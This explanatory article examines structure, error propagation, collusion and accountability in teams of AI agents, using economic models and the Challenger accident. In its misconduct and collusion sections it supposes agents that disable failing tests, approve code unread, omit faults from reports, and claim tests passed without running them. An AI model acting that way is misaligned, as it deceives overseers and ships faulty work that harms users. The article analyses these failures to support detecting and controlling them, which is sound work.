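# Roles, Hierarchy and Accountability in Teams of AI Agents

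## What roles, reporting lines and accountability mean in a team of AI agents

A team of AI agents is a group of programs, each running on a large language model, that divide a task and pass their work to one another. Developers often organise them like a company, with one agent that plans and assigns the work, some that specialise, and others that check the results. Such teams already do routine engineering. *Building effective human-agent teams*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes agents that maintain a codebase together. They sort feedback, plan, write code, review changes and report status, while people set the goals and review the output.

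For example, an online shop might have a team of five agents, set up by its head of engineering, a human. She asks the team to build a feature that lets customers reset a forgotten password through an emailed link, which must stop working after 15 minutes. A manager agent splits up the request and writes a brief for each of the others. The coder writes the program, the reviewer reads it for faults, the tester runs it, and the release agent puts the approved version on the live site.

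### Agents, roles and delegation

An agent is a language model with a goal, tools and memory that acts in repeated steps. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write one step as

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, \alpha_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, which begins with the task. The model applies the decision function $\pi$ to this history to pick an action $\alpha_t$, such as opening a file or running a test. The environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and $f$ adds the action and observation to the history. When the history grows too long for the model, $f$ shortens it, so a coder late in a long job may no longer have the words "15 minutes" in its input. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents from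 workflows, in which a developer fixes the sequence of model calls in advance, but add that errors can cascade through both.

A role is an agent's job in the team. The developer usually assigns it in a role prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before any work arrives ("You are a code reviewer", followed by what to look for). All five agents at the shop could run on the same model and differ only in their prompts, their tools and the material they receive.

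The manager is the team's orchestrator, which splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. An agent that receives its task from another agent is a sub-agent, and delegation means handing over a task with some authority to act. A developer guide from Anthropic describes sub-agents that start without the orchestrator's conversation and receive from it only the text of a prompt. The orchestrator gets back only the sub-agent's final message, which it may shorten before passing it on. If the manager leaves the 15 minutes out of its prompt, the coder can get the figure only from the project's files.

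A principal is the party an agent acts for. The shop is the principal for the team as a whole, and the manager agent is the coder's more immediate principal. A reporting line is the fixed path by which one agent's work goes to another for use, review or approval, such as the path from the coder to the reviewer.

### Where the designs came from

Computer scientists had machines delegating to one another long before language models. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of processors that share out work by bidding. A node with a task broadcasts an announcement stating what the task is, which nodes may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Other nodes rank the announcements they receive and bid on those that suit them, and the first node then awards the contract. Smith's example is a simulated network for mapping vehicle traffic. A node that can process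 signals but has no sensors announces a sensing task, a node with three sensors bids, and the award names the two sensors the bidder must use.

Smith called the two parties manager and contractor. The manager monitored the task and processed the results, while the contractor carried it out. Any node could take either role, and often held both at once under different contracts. A contractor could also split its task and become a manager itself. The hierarchy therefore formed one contract at a time as nodes divided the work, and both parties helped decide each match.

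The language-model teams of 2023 mostly had fixed roles. The earliest of them, *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), paired an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out. A human supplied an idea and two job titles, and a "stock trader" then directed a "Python programmer" in building a trading bot. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) arranged such pairs in a sequence of design, coding and testing. In each subtask, an instructor and an assistant talk until they agree on a solution. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) set up a software company with five roles (product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and quality engineer). Its agents exchanged structured documents because Hong and colleagues held that information gets garbled as it passes through free conversation. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) offered a general toolkit for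 building teams. Its agents can be backed by a model, a tool or a human, and a group chat manager can choose who speaks next and broadcast the reply to the rest.

### Five ways to connect the same agents

Team structure means who can instruct, inform and check whom. Kim and colleagues define four multi-agent structures: independent, centralised (called a hierarchy here), decentralised (a flat group) and hybrid. ChatDev and MetaGPT use a fifth, the chain. The shop could use any of the five.

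| Structure | How the work moves | What an agent sees | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent workers | Several coders each attempt the task; a last step joins their outputs | The task and its own work | Nobody |
| Chain | Manager to coder to reviewer to tester to release agent | What the earlier stages hand on | The next agents in line |
| Flat group | All five exchange messages in rounds until they agree | Everyone's messages | Any member, with no one in charge |
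| Hierarchy | The manager sends out parts and collects results | Its own part; the manager sees all results | The manager, or a reviewer it appoints |
| Hybrid | As in the hierarchy, but coder and tester may also message each other | Its own part and what peers send | The manager and some peers |

Each row leaves much undecided. The first has "Nobody" because Kim and colleagues chose a joining step that pastes the outputs together without comparing them. A step that took a vote could cancel some errors. In a hierarchy, somebody must decide whether the orchestrator can overrule a sub-agent and when it should stop asking for more work. The orchestrator is also a weak point. Reid and colleagues note that its failures reach every agent below it, because sub-agents generally can't see the whole task and so have little to check their orders against.

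Chains differ in what information they pass on. ChatDev passes only the agreed solution from one phase to the next. If the coder and reviewer argued about when the link should expire, the tester would receive the code but not their discussion. MetaGPT keeps a similar order of work but puts every document in a shared pool from which any agent can retrieve it, so the tester could check the original request and find the 15-minute expiry time.

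Agents' job titles are a poor guide to how their team is structured. In *OrgAgent*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents titles such as chief executive, chief technology officer, drafter and reviewer, and ran them in two arrangements. In one, nearly all of them, including the chief executive, worked as peers on shared information. In the other, a planning layer set the terms for a drafting and reviewing layer, and a final layer produced the answer. OrgAgent's chief compliance officer checks only whether the answer has the required format, although its title suggests a safeguard against wrongdoing.

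How an agent checks work also matters. Hong and colleagues found that their first versions of MetaGPT overlooked errors during review, so they had the engineer agent run its code against tests and try again, up to three times. If a link should expire after 15 minutes, a reviewer might only read "15" in the code, while a tester would wait 15 minutes and click the link. These are different checks, even if both agents report "approved".

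### Roles in the prompt and roles in the permissions

CAMEL's prompt for the agent that carries out instructions includes the lines "Never flip roles!" and "Never instruct me!" Li and colleagues wrote them because agents swapped roles in early trials. A prompt can make this less likely but can't prevent it entirely. If the shop's reviewer has the same tools as the coder, only an instruction in its prompt keeps it from rewriting the program it should be judging.

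Permissions work differently, because the software around the model blocks a forbidden action whatever text the model produces. *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, gives the example of a reviewer whose tool list covers only reading and searching, so it has no tool for changing files. If the developer leaves out the list, the sub-agent inherits every tool available to sub-agents, and its role again exists only in the prompt.

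How well such a restriction works depends on its details. On the same page, Anthropic describes another agent, a researcher with reading tools and a command line, as unable to write files. A command line can write files, so this is true only if another rule blocks the commands that do. Suppose, too, that the shop wants only the release agent to publish code. Claude Code has a setting that forbids the publishing command, but it applies to the main agent and all its sub-agents, so it would stop the release agent too. The shop would need something narrower, such as a login that only the release agent can use.

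Reporting lines raise the same problem. Claude Code lets a developer list which kinds of sub-agent an orchestrator may start. This enforces part of the structure, but it doesn't make the release agent wait for the reviewer. To enforce that, the shop would need a check at the point of release, such as a code repository that rejects any version the reviewer hasn't approved.

Compartmentalisation means that the system itself gives roles different access to information. MetaGPT does not do this, because each agent subscribes to the documents relevant to its role but can still read the rest of the shared pool. A Claude Code sub-agent is partly compartmentalised, since it starts without the orchestrator's conversation but may be able to read the same files.

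### How several agents go wrong together

Suppose the link goes live and works for 15 hours instead of 15 minutes, even though the reviewer and tester both approved it. Several things could have caused this.

The coder may have misread the brief and written in its notes that the link lasts 15 hours, and the tester may have built its test from those notes. This would be error propagation, in which one agent's mistake passes into the work of others. Alternatively, the brief may have given the number without a unit, and the coder and reviewer, running on the same model, may each have assumed "hours". This would be shared error, in which agents make the same mistake without passing it to one another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical bank whose five fraud-detection agents all derive from one model. All five miss a new scheme that exploits the model's blind spot, and their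 agreement makes the verdict look reliable. Using different models helps less than expected, because even models from different companies often share training data and design.

Other explanations involve misconduct, where an agent breaks a rule rather than just making a mistake. Misconduct spreads by exposure when one agent takes it up after seeing another do it, without any agreement between them. For example, the tester might disable a failing test to get a pass, and the coder might find the disabled test in the files and start doing the same. Collusion requires cooperation. The coder and reviewer would be colluding if they agreed that the reviewer would approve code unread and the coder would omit the reviewer's missed faults from its reports, an arrangement that the manager and the shop would both reject.

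All of these can leave the same "approved" line in the log. Telling them apart requires an intervention, or at least a close look at what each agent had seen. If the reviewer still arrives at "15 hours" when it gets the brief without the coder's work, the two share the error. If the coder stops disabling tests once it can no longer see the tester's example, exposure to that example was probably the cause. To detect collusion, one would look for messages between the two agents, or for favours that the reviewer does only for this coder. The remedies also differ. A clearer brief would have prevented the missing-unit error but would not prevent a deal between coder and reviewer.

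### Causing a failure, answering for it and being liable

Suppose a thief finds one of the long-lived links in an old email and empties a customer's account. Asking who is responsible combines three separate questions.

One question is what caused the failure. The coder wrote the wrong figure, but the manager contributed by giving a vague brief, the reviewer by missing the error, and the tester by copying the number. Failure attribution means trying to identify the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Even when it succeeds, the customer may still have nobody to complain to.

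Accountability is the duty of an identified party to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. The coder agent can give an explanation, possibly a false one, but it has no salary, savings or reputation to lose, and deleting it would leave no one better off. The obvious candidate is the head of engineering, whose only part in the error was setting up the team. Wang and colleagues, drawing on management research, list accountability among the main advantages of hierarchy, but that research concerns organisations with a person at the top of the reporting line. When a manager agent is at the top, the hierarchy shows where the work went, but accountability still depends on a human or company having accepted it. This is one reason for proposals to keep delegation records, which log who assigned what to whom and under whose authority.

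Statutes, contracts and courts determine legal liability, meaning who owes compensation or a penalty. A party can be liable without having made a mistake, as when an employer pays for harm that an employee did at work. The shop might owe the customer money while the head of engineering, who answers for the failure inside the company, owes nothing.

A company choosing among these structures needs evidence on three questions. How does a team's structure affect how far a mistake spreads, and what stops it? Does the structure make agents more or less likely to join in misconduct, either by agreeing to it or by copying other agents? When something goes wrong, can anyone trace it to the agent and step that caused it, and then to a person who is accountable for it?

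## What formal models of organisation predict about error and collusion

Economists and organisation theorists studied how structure affects mistakes and misconduct long before teams of AI agents existed. Many used formal models, deriving what must follow from stated assumptions about an organisation's members. For example, they can prove that two reviewers let fewer faults through than one if their mistakes are unrelated, but only measurement can establish whether the mistakes of two language-model agents are unrelated.

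### Two fallible reviewers

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared two ways of organising people who screen projects and sometimes accept a bad one or reject a good one. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if a lower bureau and then a higher bureau accept it. For an agent team, this is closer to a chain in which every stage can stop the work. In what they call a polyarchy, two firms screen separately, and a project that one firm rejects gets a second chance at the other.

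If each screener accepts a project with probability $p$, and their judgments are independent, the project's chances are

$$P_{\text{both}} = p^2, \qquad P_{\text{either}} = p + (1-p)p = p(2-p)$$

Suppose the online shop's reviewer and tester each accept sound code with probability 0.8 and faulty code with probability 0.3.

| Rule | Sound code that passes | Faulty code that passes |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 0.80 | 0.30 |
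| Both must accept | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Either may accept | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Requiring both approvals stops most of the faults that a single checker would miss, but it also blocks more than a third of the sound code. The two rules differ only when the checkers disagree, which happens for 32% of sound code and 42% of faulty code. So the choice comes down to whether code with a split verdict is worth releasing on average. Write $\alpha$ for the share of code that is sound, $z_1$ for the gain from releasing a sound piece and $z_2$ for the loss from releasing a faulty one. With $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the chances that a checker accepts sound and faulty code, letting either accept is better when

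$$\alpha z_1 \cdot 2p_1(1-p_1) > (1-\alpha) z_2 \cdot 2p_2(1-p_2)$$

If the harm from a faulty release equals the benefit from a sound one, this holds once about 57% of the code is sound. If the harm is ten times the benefit, which seems more realistic for a password link, the threshold rises to about 93%.

A team can end up with the "either" rule without anyone choosing it. Suppose the coder may resubmit rejected code, unchanged, to a new reviewer. If each reviewer independently accepts faulty code with probability 0.3, the code will be accepted within five attempts with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 0.83. As a partial remedy, Sah and Stiglitz discuss labelling rejected projects so that the next screener can apply a different standard.

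Sah and Stiglitz then drop the assumption of fixed acceptance rates and let the screeners choose their own standards to maximise expected profit. A bureau can be lenient when another will recheck its decisions. A firm in a polyarchy has to be stricter, because nobody will recheck what it accepts and some of the projects it sees are another firm's rejects. This can change which structure does better. With fixed standards, a poorer mix of projects favours requiring both screeners to accept, but in their worked case with adjustable standards, letting either accept earned more whenever fewer than half of the projects were good.

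In the shop, telling the reviewer about the tester might therefore change the reviewer's 0.8 and 0.3. The screeners in the formal model adjust because they aim for profit, but a language model whose prompt mentions a second check may not adjust in the same direction, or at all.

A later paper, *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988), works out the best size for a committee and how many members should have to approve, weighing fewer errors against the cost of more evaluations. With the shop's numbers, a majority vote among three independent checkers would pass 0.896 of the sound code and 0.216 of the faulty code. Both rates are better than a single checker's, but the vote would take up to three evaluations instead of one.

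### When the reviewers share a blind spot

Sah and Stiglitz mention in a footnote that their formulas assume independent judgments. Most of the benefit of a second checker rests on that footnote. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two checkers' verdicts on code of the same quality, the formulas become

$$P_{\text{both}} = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p), \qquad P_{\text{either}} = p(2-p) - \rho\,p(1-p)$$

At $\rho = 0.5$, the rule requiring both checkers to accept passes 0.195 of the faulty code, about twice as much as before. At $\rho = 1$ the checkers always agree, so both rules pass 0.8 of the sound code and 0.3 of the faulty code, as a single checker would. The second checker still costs money but never changes the outcome, and a vote among three such checkers is no better than using one.

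Agents probably sit some way along this scale. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) note that agents running on similar models often go wrong in the same way, which makes their verdicts less independent than those of human colleagues. A second problem they mention is that agents tend to go along with what they are told, even when it is false. A tester that reads "approved by reviewer" before starting may therefore be less independent than one that doesn't.

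Withholding information can help with that second problem. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a system for writing documents in which one agent drafts, a second checks the draft against its sources, and a third judges the argument without access to those sources. The software enforces this separation, so the two checkers don't work on identical material. But separation can't remove a blind spot that both checkers inherit from the model, and Waites ran every agent on a single model family. The agent that checked sources classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. There was no comparison run in which the checkers shared everything, so this figure can't show how much the separation contributed.

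### Several workers and a hub

Most agent teams also divide a task into parts, which gives mistakes more places to start. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, models $n$ agents that each handle one part and each get it wrong with probability $p$. A single surviving error ruins the result. The team may also have a hub, an agent that sees every part before they are combined and catches a share $d$ of the errors. The chances of failure are

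$$F_{\text{no hub}} = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad F_{\text{hub}} = 1-\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

If five workers each err 10% of the time and a hub catches 70% of errors, the team fails 41% of the time without the hub and 14% with it. One agent doing one part would fail 10% of the time, so splitting the job multiplies the failure rate by about 4.1 without the hub and 1.4 with it. Banu warns against plugging measured amplification figures, such as those of Kim and colleagues, into these formulas, because the figures average over many different tasks.

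The model also implies that a hub must catch a larger share of errors as a team grows. To hold failure at 14% with ten workers, it would need to catch about 85% of errors while reading twice as much. Banu assumes that the catch rate stays roughly constant from one part to another, which looks optimistic for a language model with a limited context.

Mistakes that workers share cause fewer team failures than independent ones, but the failures are harder to catch. If all five workers misread the brief in the same one case out of ten, the team without a hub fails only 10% of the time, because the errors coincide. In each failure, though, every worker is wrong. Banu's hub finds errors partly by comparing the workers' outputs with one another, and five identical wrong answers contain no discrepancy, so the hub would have to compare them with the original request.

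Banu's hub can miss errors but never adds any. A real orchestrator can add them, for instance by writing a vague brief. If the hub itself spoils the result with probability $h$, the chance of failure becomes

$$1-(1-h)\bigl(1-p(1-d)\bigr)^n$$

For the team of five, a hub that spoils one job in ten raises the failure rate from 14% to about 23%. The team would do better without the hub only if the hub spoiled more than about 31% of jobs. On these numbers, even a rather careless hub is worth having, provided that it catches 70% of the workers' errors.

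Chains have a different weakness, which is that work changes hands. Banu proves a second result about this, using mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $S$ be everything the sending agent holds, $o$ the message that the next agent receives and $r$ the result that the next agent needs. Then

$$\Delta I = I(S;r) - I(o;r) \ge 0$$

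A summary can't contain more information about the result than the material it summarises, so each handoff at best preserves information. Banu gives the example, with invented numbers, of a bug fix in three steps of 100 tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes). One agent uses 300 tokens. Three agents use 390, because each of the two handoffs takes 25 tokens for the message and 20 for rebuilding the lost context. This limit on summaries assumes that the receiver has only the summary, so it doesn't apply to a tester who can open the original request and read "15 minutes" there.

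### Watches built from sub-assemblies

Interruptions are a reason to divide a task into many parts, even though more handoffs mean more chances to lose information. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and if he puts it down to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When the phone interrupts him, he loses only his work on the current unit.

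Simon set the chance of an interruption at 0.01 for each part added and calculated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. The intuition is right but the arithmetic isn't. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for an engineering course at MIT, gives the correction. If an interruption occurs with probability $p$ at each step and destroys the current assembly, the expected number of steps needed to finish an assembly of $k$ parts is

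$$S_k = \frac{(1-p)^{-k}-1}{p}$$

Tempus needs about 2.3 million steps to finish a single assembly of 1,000 parts. Hora needs about 1,174 steps in total to finish 111 assemblies of ten, so Hora is about 1,973 times as fast. Simon used the work lost per interruption where he needed the work lost per finished assembly.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the watchmakers are interrupted. If the chance of an interruption at each step is one in 10,000, the same formula gives Tempus about 1,052 steps and Hora about 1,111. Tempus is then faster because Hora must also fit the units together. Saltzer's arguments against hierarchy include the extra components it requires and the difficulty of finding the right way to divide a system among thousands of plausible wrong ones.

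For an agent, an interruption could be a crashed run or a history that outgrows the model's context. The shop's coder could guard against both by saving the email, the web form and the code that creates the link as separate finished pieces. But no part in Simon's parable is ever defective, so it shows that stable units limit how much work an interruption destroys, not how far a mistake spreads. If the code that creates the link is saved as finished with the wrong expiry time, other agents may build on the error, so each piece needs a check before anyone relies on it.

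Simon also uses "hierarchy" broadly, to mean parts within parts, with or without a boss. He remarks that even in human organisations the formal hierarchy "exists only on paper", because people deal with one another in many ways outside the lines of authority. His parable therefore supports modular work but gives no reason to put a manager agent in charge of the modules. Saltzer similarly distinguishes two uses of hierarchy, stability and delegation. Internet names use hierarchy for delegation rather than to protect half-finished work from interruptions. A central body creates "edu" and leaves it to someone else to name everything inside it.

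### Matching the structure to the task

The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith argued in 1974 that a team's structure should depend on how much information the parts of a divided task need to exchange. In Waites's summary of the theory, routine tasks suit a hierarchy with narrow channels of communication. Uncertain tasks with interdependent parts need more capacity, which an organisation can get from direct contact between people in different branches, spare resources or better information systems. Waites applies this to agents, arguing that a limited context window constrains a model much as limited attention constrains a person.

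Building the reset link is a routine job, so a manager agent could write the whole brief in advance. Suppose instead that the link fails for some customers on some phones and nobody knows why. The coder and tester would then need to swap findings as they come up, and sending each one through the manager would slow the work and probably lose detail. Under Galbraith's theory, the hierarchy suits the first job and something like the hybrid suits the second.

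The claim that the best structure depends on the task is looser than the others and has no formula behind it. It fits almost any results unless someone specifies beforehand which task features call for which structure. Lattimer and colleagues organised the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams. The better arrangement varied with the task, and choosing it gained up to 13 percentage points. That supports the general idea of fitting structure to task. To test Galbraith's more specific idea, researchers would have to grade tasks for uncertainty and interdependence first, then see whether those grades predict which arrangement works better.

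### Buying a supervisor's silence

The workers and checkers in these models make honest mistakes, but in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole considers a supervisor who might be dishonest. A worker does a job for a principal while a supervisor watches. Output depends on the worker's productivity and effort. The worker knows both, while the principal sees only the output, so a productive worker can pass for an unproductive one and earn the same pay with less effort. Sometimes the supervisor obtains proof of the worker's productivity. Tirole assumes that the supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it.

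The worker would lose those easy terms if the proof came out, and so has a reason to pay the supervisor to suppress it. The principal can respond by paying the supervisor at least as much to report the proof as the worker would offer for silence. The worker then pays no bribe, but the possibility of one has made supervision more expensive.

As a simplified case with people instead of agents, suppose a contractor saves £100 by skipping a security test, and an inspector finds proof. Skipping the test costs the shop £500 on average. If the inspector earns a flat wage, both gain from a bribe of less than £100 to hide the proof, so they can agree on one. If the shop instead pays the inspector a bonus of slightly more than £100 for each proven fault, the contractor can't profitably match it, and the shop still saves nearly £400. The scheme works only if the inspector can't invent faults, because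 the bonus would reward false reports too.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor makes the deal after finding something. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a deal made in advance, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to look. A reviewer that agrees to approve code without reading it would fit this second type, while one that finds a fault and conceals it would fit Tirole's. They show that the principal can ignore advance deals when supervision is cheap and likely to find something.

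According to *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996), giving middle managers more discretion, rather than tighter rules, can prevent deals between them and the workers below them. This result holds only if such deals reduce the organisation's output and some of the parties know things the others don't.

### Sharing a reward among a team

A team can also underperform without any secret deal. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed free riding, in which members slack because they share the proceeds of everyone's work. In a team of five, for example, each person's effort might cost them 30 and add 100 to the team's output. All five would be better off if everyone worked, but an outsider can observe only the total output. If they split it equally, someone who slacks loses 20, a fifth of 100, and saves 30.

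Dividing the money differently doesn't help. Since nobody can tell who slacked, the rule has to deter all five people by cutting each person's pay by at least 30 whenever output drops to 400. Those cuts add up to 150, but the team has only 100 less to share. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's article, proves the general case in which effort can vary continuously, showing that no rule that always pays out the entire output can sustain the efficient level of effort in a team of two or more.

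The solution is to let the pay rule withhold money. Suppose each member receives 40 if output reaches 500 and nothing otherwise. A member who slacks saves 30 in effort but loses 40 in pay, so each does best to work as long as the others do. The members' pay totals 200, so someone outside the team has to take the remaining 300, or the entire output if it falls below 500. Holmstrom gives that role to the principal and concludes that firms whose owners are partly separate from the workers have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among their members.

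The scheme is fragile because anyone who expects even one colleague to slack has no reason to work, since the pay will be zero regardless. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that it also fails in general when members dislike risk. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, consider another remedy, declaring a single person responsible for the outcome.

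### Agents without wages or careers

Tirole's and Holmstrom's models depend on self-interest, so they don't fit AI agents well. Lattimer and colleagues note that agents don't have the same incentives and motivations as people. Promising the shop's reviewer agent a bonus for each fault it finds wouldn't help, because the agent has no use for money and no career to protect. Holmstrom's payment for reaching the target is useless for the same reason.

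If agents gain nothing from shortcuts, collusion could become either rarer or harder to prevent. On Tirole's assumptions there would be none, because an agent with nothing to gain has no reason to buy silence. But his remedy is to outbid the bribe, and a reviewer agent might keep quiet without one. It might accept the coder agent's excuse for a skipped test because models tend to agree with what they are told. Or the two agents, as copies of one model, might both judge the test pointless and leave it out of their reports. The principal would then have no bribe to outbid and would have to rely on controls that involve no payment, such as limiting what the coder can send to the reviewer, or blocking a release until the testing software itself reports a pass.

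That last control would also help meet Tirole's assumption that a supervisor can't forge evidence. An agent can write "all tests passed" without having run any. A log that the testing software writes and no agent can edit comes closer to the proof in his model.

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so the score works somewhat like pay. If they train several agents together on one team score, they face a version of Holmstrom's problem, because a low score doesn't show which agent lowered it. One agent's poor work can go uncorrected, or even be reinforced, when the others do well enough to raise the team score. This can happen when no agent is trying to save effort.

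Once a team is at work, however, its owner can observe far more than Holmstrom's principal, who sees only the final output. Developers can record each agent's messages and actions. Lattimer and colleagues point out that they can also roll an agent back, replay its work and fork it to try an alternative. The shop could restart the password job from just before the reviewer's approval, with a different reviewer, and see whether the 15-hour link still goes live. A single rerun would prove little, because a model can give different answers to the same input, so the shop would have to compare each reviewer's failure rate over many reruns.

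## What accident inquiries in human organisations found

Accident inquiries work backwards from a disaster through testimony, memos and minutes, and designers of agent teams borrow from them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) takes from aviation the idea of an authority gradient, a gap in rank or experience so wide that juniors stop voicing concerns. The paper suggests that an agent inclined to follow instructions may be similarly reluctant to challenge a request.

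### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings should have sealed the gap between steel segments. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, traced the accident to that joint and to a flawed decision to launch.

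NASA had a reporting line meant to catch such problems. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, certified them to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Marshall reported to the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, who reported to Jesse Moore at headquarters.

On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers heard that the temperature would fall well below freezing. On the coldest launch so far, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and an unusual amount of hot gas had got past them. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended not launching below 53°F. A senior Marshall official said he was appalled, and Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, disputed the engineers' reading of the data. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call and took about thirty minutes. During the break, two engineers kept objecting. A senior vice-president then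 asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Nobody spoke when Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed.

Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening it had instead tried to prove that they would fail, and couldn't. There was too little data on cold launches for either side to prove its case, so the outcome depended on which side had the burden of proof.

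The dispute went no further up the management chain. Reinartz testified that he chose not to raise it with Aldrich. He and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich late that night about the ships that were to recover the boosters, but did not mention the dispute. Mulloy believed the O-ring issue belonged at his own level of management and had been resolved there. In the morning the two men told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed. Lucas told neither Aldrich nor Moore, explaining to the Commission, "That is not the reporting channel." Aldrich, Moore and the launch director all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

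Nobody had to lie for this to happen, because Thiokol really had recommended launch, and the message sent upwards contained that verdict without the argument behind it. The same thing had happened more slowly a year earlier. After the 53°F flight, Thiokol and Marshall prepared an 18-page analysis for the lower-level reviews, warning that cold made leaks more likely. The Commission found that by the time the analysis reached headquarters, it had shrunk to a one-page chart that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature. An "approved" from the online shop's reviewer agent could hide how close the decision was in the same way.

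### How damage came to count as normal

Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it eroded one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they kept flying. After more damage in 1984, they justified continuing to fly by calculating that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, which left a margin of about 5%.

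In April 1985 a ring in another of the booster's joints lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Mulloy responded with a launch constraint, a formal notice that the problem had to be dealt with before the next flight, and then waived it for six flights in a row. That December a Thiokol engineer proposed closing the problem in the tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission later asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." After his proposal, staff marked the problem as closed, by mistake according to Mulloy, so it did not come up as an open constraint in Challenger's readiness review.

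The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes how NASA accepted one anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged O-rings was routine. Her chapter *System Effects* explains why each step seemed sensible at the time. A clean flight often followed a bad one, which suggested the latest fix had worked. Some incidents were so odd that a repeat seemed unlikely. Others became so common that engineers took them as a sign the shuttle was behaving as predicted.

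Every safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was harmless, but safe returns were weak evidence of that. If each flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would have been $0.96^{24}$, or about 0.38.

NASA's own records held stronger evidence. On the eve of the launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights that had suffered damage. These ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. The pattern appears only when the undamaged flights are included. Joints of the type that failed on Challenger had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

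$$\binom{7}{4}\Big/\binom{24}{4} = \frac{35}{10626} \approx 0.003$$

Neither NASA nor Thiokol made this comparison before the accident.

The Commission criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them, while Vaughan attributes the failure to "structural secrecy". She argues that people throughout NASA knew about the erosion, but senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers to say how dangerous it was, so reviewers at each level ratified the judgment of the level below. The Commission's evidence gives some support to both explanations. Headquarters received a detailed history of the erosion in August 1985 and could have acted on it, but it did not receive the warning about cold or hear about the dispute the night before the launch.

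Later events favour Vaughan's account. NASA replaced the managers involved and tightened its procedures, yet in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam damaged the wing during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had come to treat it as an acceptable risk. While Columbia was in orbit, managers turned down engineers' request for satellite images of the damage. Much the same pattern had recurred under different managers. The official inquiry agreed with Vaughan, but it was not an independent check on her account, because she had joined its staff and written a chapter of its report.

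### Normal accidents and the aircraft carriers

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will eventually fail however carefully people run them. These technologies are interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or expected, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. In a later essay in The Montreal Review, *Normal Accidents Living with High Risk Technologies*, Perrow reserved the term "normal accident" for cases where everyone tries hard to be safe and small failures still combine into a cascade. He wrote that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima met that definition.

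Perrow argued that reorganising such a system does not help, because the two properties call for opposite structures. The people closest to the trouble need freedom to work out what is happening when parts interact in unexpected ways, but everyone needs to follow central orders without debate when events move fast.

Adding safeguards may not help either, because each one makes the system more complex. On Challenger's boosters, for example, technicians pumped air into the joints to check that the O-rings would seal. Higher pressure made the check more reliable but also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. In the nozzle joints, damage occurred on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56% at 100 and 88% at 200. Other procedures changed during those years, so pressure may not explain the whole increase.

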